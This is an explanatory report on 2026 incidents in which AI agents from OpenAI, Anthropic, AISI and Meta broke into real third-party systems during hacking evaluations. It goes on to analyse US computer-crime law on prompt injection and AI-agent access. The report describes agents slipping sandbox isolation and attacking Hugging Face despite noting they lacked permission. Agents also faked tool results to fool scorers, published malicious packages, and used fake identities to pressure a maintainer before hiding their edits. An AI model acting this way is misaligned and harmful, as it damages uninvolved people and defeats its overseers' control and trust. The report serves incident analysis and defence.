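In 2026, tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led to intrusions when the AI agents attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The organisations were measuring how well the agents could hack. They had every right to run these tests, unlike the spies who posed as authorised testers when they used Claude in 2025.

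These tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises. Testers want to measure the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. This is reasonable, because a blocked request reveals little about a model's skill. But with the filters off, only the model's training and the isolation of the test protect other people's systems.

### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's servers

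OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed no other method. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them study the agents' records for six days.

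The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. But they could download software from a package server that OpenAI ran, and that server could reach the internet.

There had been two months of warnings. OpenAI traced the trouble to training runs in May on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent couldn't open the online documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server. Other agents left notes on the server asking for missing files, and the notes grew into a message board. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff found agents in an ExploitGym run using the message board and probing the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew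 about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had found new ways onto the internet, and they soon had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, out of tens of thousands in the test, and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. They started with login credentials that its users had left exposed online, then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for databases and cloud accounts. About 95% of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters off.

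The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check how they got the flags, so many looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The attack was pointless either way, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

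These models write out their reasoning, and many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the task. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A third stopped, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the third agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The agent that posted "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face, whereas in Iowa there was a real question about whether the state could permit entry to a county's courthouse.

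Some agents refused to take part. Others joined the attack but objected to particular tactics. For example, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

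Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and an alert there led staff to the test. On 20 July they matched credentials in the agents' files with ones stolen from Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

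The attack involved other outsiders besides Hugging Face. The agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left exposed, and used it as a base. Modal told Axios that its own platform was not compromised (*Scoop*, 2026). The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

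### What came out later about OpenAI's agents

In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When its moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

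TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. These were not necessarily all break-ins, since OpenAI's description also covers models that used the internet in ways it hadn't intended. In its August technical report, OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. That description may still fit the attack's severity, but it doesn't fit agents acting outside their limits, which evidently happened many times.

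The independent investigation can't establish how common the behaviour was, because OpenAI set its scope. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at one week and seven agreed questions. This scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removals. They took no payment. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found several errors by these agents and admit that they might have missed deliberate deception. The broad findings seem solid, since OpenAI's own account agrees with most of them, but the percentages for motives are rough.

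### Six runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents and has since reported a fourth.

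All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises involving an environment from Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limit on where to look for the flag. But the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

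The most harmful incident happened because Irregular had given an invented target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the mock company, found the real one online and broke into it. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. The retailer's sample rules guard against this kind of accident by giving its invented customers addresses at example.com.

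In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the mock company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. To open a PyPI account it needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to buy one, then found an email provider that didn't require a number. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

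In the last incident, an internal research model could not reach its mock target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. When it later worked out that the computer it had entered belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that only its newest model stopped, but it warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight, because the three models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and the newest one had broken into a real company before it stopped.

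Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July but could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### A stranger's software project

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having agents based on seven models try to break into them. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it gave the agents internet access on purpose, so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

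Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agents' instructions listed which networks were in and out of scope, but gave no rules for using the public internet and didn't prohibit social engineering. In several runs, a configuration error also put the intended way into the network out of scope, so an agent that took its instructions literally would have found no permitted solution.

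The worst behaviour came from a Mythos 5 run that lasted more than 30 hours. The agent couldn't get into the simulated target, so it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for names connected with the target. It then proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code.

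AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it credits this largely to people being careful. The maintainer said no, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

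Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These shares are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The other models may also have been less capable of such attacks.

Meta disclosed in August that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access during a security evaluation, and that the model had hacked into an outside organisation's systems, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

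The three cases with detailed reports differ most in how the testers set and enforced the limits:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the testers state the scope? | Yes, by naming the only permitted method | No limit on where to look, and a false statement that there was no internet access | Partly: they listed networks but gave no rules for the internet |
| Did they enforce it? | Yes, but the agents got round the isolation | No, because of a misunderstanding | Not on the internet, which they left open deliberately |
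| Did the agents have reason to know the target was real? | Yes, and many wrote that it was off limits | Little at first, more as each attack went on | Probably, since real people replied, but AISI isn't certain what the agents concluded |
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI about a week later | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, after three days |

### Faulty set-ups, impossible tasks or misaligned models

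Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. There is a good case for this, because Anthropic had told Claude to attack and wrongly told it that nothing within reach was real. If the connection had been closed, as everyone thought it was, no outsider would have been harmed.

But this explanation doesn't account for everything Claude did. Anthropic suggests that when Claude recognised a real system and continued, it assumed the system was part of the challenge, though Anthropic reports such reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. In the other two, Claude seems more likely to have known it was attacking a real company and continued anyway. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

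AISI's test, which also involved Mythos 5, casts further doubt on a purely operational explanation. AISI hadn't told the model that the internet was unavailable, yet the model invented people to deceive a real maintainer, which was arguably worse than what it did in Anthropic's test. The model may still have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, and AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed. But a false statement in the prompt can't fully explain the model's behaviour in both tests.

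OpenAI and AISI both put some of the blame on tasks that were impossible or seemed so. OpenAI's evidence is that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

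Impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior either. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, a low estimate, and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. Some of the others may not have found it. AISI reports that some of its agents broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. People also often face impossible tasks at work without breaking into another company. An impossible task gives an agent a motive to cheat, but the agent could instead report that the task can't be done.

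OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned and has evidence of how this happened. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the code into its answer and received a high reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The faulty set-up and the misaligned model are therefore partly the same problem, because flawed training tasks rewarded cheating and the resulting model went on to cheat when it met flawed test tasks.

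The agents' interest in hiding their methods also points to misalignment. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. The fakes they found were all small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was almost always to fool the automatic scorer. There was little sign of agents trying to deceive OpenAI's staff, which is a reason not to read the episode as a rebellion. But a model that has learned to falsify records to fool a scorer could also do so to fool a human reviewer.

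A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software around it. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. This preliminary result suggests that the testers' choices mattered a great deal. Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for tests on this scale. If half of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked outside systems, 100 still would. Agents in ScopeBench often broke explicit limits, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on instructions.

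The evidence points to a mix of causes. Mistakes in the set-up explain how the agents could reach outsiders, and impossible tasks help explain which agents tried. Neither explains why agents continued after noting that they had no permission. Misalignment is the most convincing explanation for that, especially in OpenAI's case. The evidence for misalignment is weakest for the Claude model that stopped once it knew its target was real.

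All three organisations were judging their own mistakes, and Anthropic's explanation is the most favourable to its own models. METR was discussing an independent review with Anthropic and with AISI, which should help with this problem.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also strengthening the barriers between test agents and the internet, and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

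OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the new monitoring because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the incident. An alert also isn't enough, since OpenAI got one on 27 June and the staff on call let the run continue. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the better monitoring because it makes stopping the default, as the stop conditions in the retailer's sample rules do.

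Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously. It also thinks that a clearer prompt, stating which systems were in and out of scope, would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a prompt would be easy to write, but OpenAI's agents ignored fairly clear instructions.

AISI is giving its hacking tests the detailed network controls its other evaluations already had, and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Staff will have to justify internet access each time. They will also check that every task has a permitted solution, which is perhaps the most useful reform for its cost. AISI concedes that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

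Cutting a test off from the internet makes it less realistic, and if the model stops whenever a monitor flags a problem, testers may never see the model's full ability. Testers could recover some realism by building imitations of sites such as GitHub inside the sandbox. An agent might then send fake identities to a simulated maintainer, which would reveal the same behaviour without involving a stranger.

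### Good intentions, and ordinary use

Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, and this affected how the company responded. Unlike a thief, OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found, helped repair the flaws in the package server and published a long account. But for Hugging Face, the break-in itself was much like any other. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to the test, its private data left its servers, and its staff had to deal with the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI couldn't call off the attack because it didn't know it was happening.

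A test can become an intrusion without anyone deciding to exceed their permission. OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own mock targets, but not on other companies' servers. Testers with good intentions can also be careless. OpenAI had several warnings, Anthropic didn't confirm that the machines were offline, and AISI gave capable hacking agents an open connection without watching them in real time. Although OpenAI meant no harm, US state attorneys general have asked it to preserve its records.

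These cases are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. The testers had removed safeguards and asked the models to hack, and some of the agents could work for days. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A refund agent settling a £40 complaint has a simpler job and fewer tools, and its provider's filters are on. These incidents don't show how often such an agent would break into the courier's computers.

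The spreadsheet task is more relevant to the retailer than the attack on Hugging Face, because it was ordinary office work. The agent couldn't open the documents it needed and tried to force access to them. It was still in training and lacked the protections of a released product, but a refund agent will also meet tasks it can't complete, for example when the courier's agent doesn't reply. The retailer can easily test for this by making the courier script return an error and checking whether the agent passes the case to a person or tries something nobody permitted.

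If the retailer uses an AI agent to attack its staging copy, it is in a position much closer to that of OpenAI or AISI. Anthropic's incidents show that believing the copy is offline isn't enough. Before the test starts on 11 January, an engineer should try to reach the live mailbox, the courier and an outside website from inside the staging copy, and confirm that every attempt fails.

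## What the law requires and forbids

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing of their own models, to find and reduce risks that could spread across the EU. A model is presumed to belong to this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet the testing requirement up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

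The retailer doesn't have this duty, because it only rents its model. But it holds customers' addresses, and the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations that handle personal data to test their security regularly where the risk calls for it. A refund agent that can look up any customer's address surely needs some testing, although the regulation doesn't mention hostile emails.

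None of these duties gives anyone a right to attack someone else's system, because the owner of a computer usually decides who may test it. OpenAI has to attack its own models, but its staff could commit a crime if they knowingly tried the same attack on the retailer's refund agent without permission.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

American lawyers have argued about AI agents mostly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It carries criminal penalties, and victims can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a victim who sues over unauthorised access has to prove:

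- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond it.
- The defendant obtained information as a result.
- The information came from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the internet.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

It is a separate offence to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and, by doing so, intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation.

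Suppose the rival shop rents servers in Virginia for its refund agent, and the retailer's tester sends the agent the email with the fake note from the finance department. Sending an email to a public address is probably not unauthorised access. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a builder sued a union whose campaign had flooded it with emails and phone calls. A federal appeals court dismissed the unauthorised-access claims because the builder hadn't adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to email it. But the court let the damage claim continue, since the flood had made it harder for the builder to send and receive messages. The tester's single email is therefore fairly safe on this point, but sending 2,000 might not be.

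Authorisation becomes harder to judge once the agent replies with another customer's address. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A man working with the FBI paid Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, to search a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. It asked whether the gates were "up or down", meaning whether a person may enter a computer, or a particular area inside it such as a file, folder or database. Someone who may enter doesn't exceed authorised access by having a bad purpose. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

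The intent requirement gives well-meaning testers less protection than they might expect, because courts ask whether the person meant to access the computer, and generally not whether they meant harm. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar conclude in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that good motives would not protect someone who had no authorisation, and that only prior consent removes the risk.

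"Damage" means impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have mostly held that disclosing information isn't damage, so the leaked address probably doesn't qualify. A planted sentence that changes how the rival's agent treats other customers is much more likely to. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to an attack, but the Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that it covers only technological harms. So the £400 refund might not count towards the $5,000, but an investigator's bill for working out what happened probably would.

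### Whether a hostile prompt is a break-in

Before *Van Buren*, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Four read the phrase broadly and included access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or terms of service. Three read it narrowly and required the user to get past a technical barrier. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied both readings to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. Two broke the access rule on the narrow reading, and as many as seven did on the broad one. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, which the Court largely did in *Van Buren*.

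Siva Kumar and colleagues don't list prompt injection, but it resembles two of the attacks they did consider. In an evasion attack, an input causes the system to give a wrong answer, as when harmless-looking additions get malicious software past a virus scanner. They found that this broke the law on no reading. In a reprogramming attack, the input makes the system do a job its owner never intended, which they thought would count as damage. The fake finance note fools the refund agent and also makes it do something its owner forbids, so the comparison supports either answer. Their examples were also systems that return a classification, and none could make payments.

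Albert and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, this time focusing on prompt injection. They consider liability almost certain for someone with no right to use the system at all, such as a thief with a stolen staff login. For a member of the public using a public chatbot, they find that the answer depends on what the "areas" of a language model are, and *Van Buren* contains support for two views. In some passages, exceeding access involves entering a forbidden area. On that view, a person who talks a model into revealing secrets hasn't entered the area, just as someone who tricks the occupant of a closed room into telling him something hasn't entered the room. Other passages require only that the person obtain information from an off-limits area, which he can do without entering it.

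An agent with tools is probably an easier case for a prosecutor than the chatbots that Albert and colleagues mostly discuss. It is hard to say where one area of a language model ends and another begins, but the rival's order database is separate from its mailbox and has its own login. The Supreme Court also gave databases as one example of an area.

The tester could reply that the rival's agent opened the database, using the rival's own password. Kilovaty (2024), writing about chatbots in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. There too, the site's own software carries out the attacker's instructions, yet the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal. Kilovaty argues that prompt injection deserves the same treatment.

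Kilovaty acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a "speed bump", and it is unclear which one a model's training resembles. A refund agent that resists nearly every hostile email may still pay anyone who keeps sending them, and a judge could reasonably call its training a weak barrier or no barrier. The retailer would be safer and in a stronger legal position if its refund software refused to look up any order except the sender's.

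Indirect injection raises a further difficulty. If an attacker hides instructions in the courier's tracking notes, the retailer's agent fetches them in the course of its work. The attacker may never have contacted the retailer's computers, and the party whose agent did so had no idea what it was reading. Albert and colleagues suggest that a court could treat this innocent party as the attacker's tool, but they call the theory novel. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, whose subtitle describes such attacks as falling "through the cracks" of cybercrime law, reaches a similar conclusion about the gap. The table gives the position as Albert and colleagues see it, for attackers who already have ordinary access:

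| Attack | Unauthorised access to information | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection that only extracts information | Arguable; depends on what counts as an "area" | Unlikely |
| Indirect injection that only extracts information | Less likely, because an innocent party does the accessing | Unlikely |
| Direct injection that disrupts or corrupts the system | Arguable, if the attacker also obtains information | Likely if it affects service to other users |
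| Indirect injection that disrupts or corrupts the system | Uncertain; needs a novel theory | Uncertain, because an innocent party arguably sends the harmful text |

A defendant could also invoke the First Amendment, since the "command" is ordinary English. In a case about students who planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's subway for free, a judge suggested that the damage provision covers something more technical than giving information to an audience, but the case settled before he could write an opinion. Albert and colleagues think a damage claim based on a plain-language prompt might well fail for this reason. The argument looks much weaker for the refund email, which is a lie told to get money.

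That lie is a crime in its own right. The federal wire fraud law covers schemes to get money by deceiving people over electronic networks, whether or not anyone accesses a computer. So a fraudster who keeps the £400 could still be charged with wire fraud even if prompt injection turns out not to be hacking. The uncertainty in the CFAA matters more to a researcher who takes nothing and reports the flaw.

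### What the 2022 prosecution policy leaves open

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers someone whose only reason for getting into a computer is an honest attempt to find, study or fix a security flaw (Ferber, McClelland and colleagues, *DOJ's New CFAA Policy*). The person must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The policy doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet.

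A researcher who buys a kettle from the rival, attacks only that order and reports the flaw the same day would have a good claim to this protection. But the department could change the policy at any time, as Albert and colleagues point out. The policy also doesn't stop the rival from suing under the CFAA, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

State law can reach people who have permission to use a system. In *Commonwealth v. Wallace* (2024), the Virginia Supreme Court held that a bank customer entitled to use a cash machine had used a computer "without authority" when she deposited forged cheques there. *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law* treats the decision as a danger to ethical hackers, who also use systems in ways the owners didn't intend. The precedent is awkward for the tester because the hostile email also puts false content through a channel open to every customer.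 A researcher who didn't intend to keep the money would still have a defence to the fraud part of the charge.

Breaking a contract is a separate legal risk. The data company hiQ won a ruling that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn probably didn't violate the CFAA, but it later lost on the contract claim because it had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement and broken it. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. A researcher with an account at a model provider has accepted the provider's terms, though someone who only emails the rival's shop may never have accepted any.

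Copyright law has also worried researchers, and *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) includes it among the main risks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it recommended against one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. The refusal therefore matters less than it might seem to, because researchers don't need an exemption if a jailbreak prompt doesn't circumvent an access control. A formal exemption would still have given them more reassurance than they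 can infer from the Office's reasons for refusing one.

Companies sometimes describe unwelcome prompts as hacking. In 2024 OpenAI told a federal court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI didn't sue the newspaper for hacking, but such an accusation might deter a researcher without the *Times*'s legal resources.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: who accessed the shop

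If an AI agent sends the hostile email, a court must also decide whose access it was. In a case about shopping, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, partly answered this question on 4 August 2026.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks Comet's AI assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the browser carries out. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

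The appeals court removed it. According to the law firm WSGR's reconstruction of the reasoning, the judges found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They also decided that the user, not Perplexity, had used the assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. The assistant itself couldn't be the offender either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, particularly when Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

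Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their passwords, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. The court in Amazon's case distinguished that ruling because Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook. The 2016 ruling still matters to a tester, because if the rival writes to say that the emails must stop, the next email will be harder to defend.

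The new ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions the court didn't decide, including whether the access was authorised, whether Amazon had suffered $5,000 of loss, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. The judges were only assessing Amazon's chances at an early stage of the case. They also said that Perplexity might still be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and that Amazon could regulate its users through its terms of service.

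The decision gives someone who directs an attacking agent more reason for worry than comfort. If a tester tells an agent on their own laptop to attack the rival's refund desk, then under the court's reasoning the tester, not the software, is the one who accessed it. In a comment in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. A shopper who wants a kettle has a better defense against such a claim than someone who sends a fake note from the finance department.

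The ruling does more for makers of testing tools. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, says CFAA risk often comes up when it advises developers, even those who only make tools for others to use. The ruling helps a maker whose program runs entirely on the user's machine, as Promptfoo's scanner does. It helps much less if a hosted service sends the attacks from its own servers, because the lack of a direct connection from Perplexity's servers was central to its success. It doesn't help a developer that runs its own agents on its own computers, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because there is no separate user to whom a court could attribute the access.

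On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and now alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

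At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim in Amazon's amended case about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims have survived only to the next stage. But the August ruling depended on how one version of the product worked, so Amazon might still get a different result with another version.

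### When nobody meant to attack

Agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have broken rules on other people's systems without being told to target those systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers such cases, and as of August 2026 no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, written for the law firm Ballard Spahr, argue that a company could plausibly be liable if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some route to the internet. The provision they cite applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage", and such a company has arguably disregarded a known risk. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released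 a self-copying program in 1988, intending it to spread quietly and show how weak network security was. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. The appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to cause damage.

*Morris* is less helpful to this argument than it seems, because Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, even though he didn't intend the crashes. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, a carmaker likewise deliberately sent out a software update that allegedly had harmful effects. The recklessness provision also requires intentional access, though recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI intended its agents to attack mock targets. A prosecutor would have to show that it also intended them to enter Hugging Face's servers, or persuade a court that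 an agent's choices count as its operator's.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three cases of hacking by an AI agent. If a user tells an agent to hack a stranger's system, the agent is the user's instrument, and the user's intent is clear. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, much depends on how foreseeable the intrusion was. If the agent does something that nobody intended or could reasonably have expected, criminal intent is hard to prove.

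The firm adds that under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew that fact. Earlier warnings count as well, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June alert. That looks more like poor judgement than deliberate ignorance, but it makes the later attack harder to describe as unforeseeable. Anthropic has a better argument on intent because it believed its test machines were offline, but that mistake doesn't excuse its failure to check.

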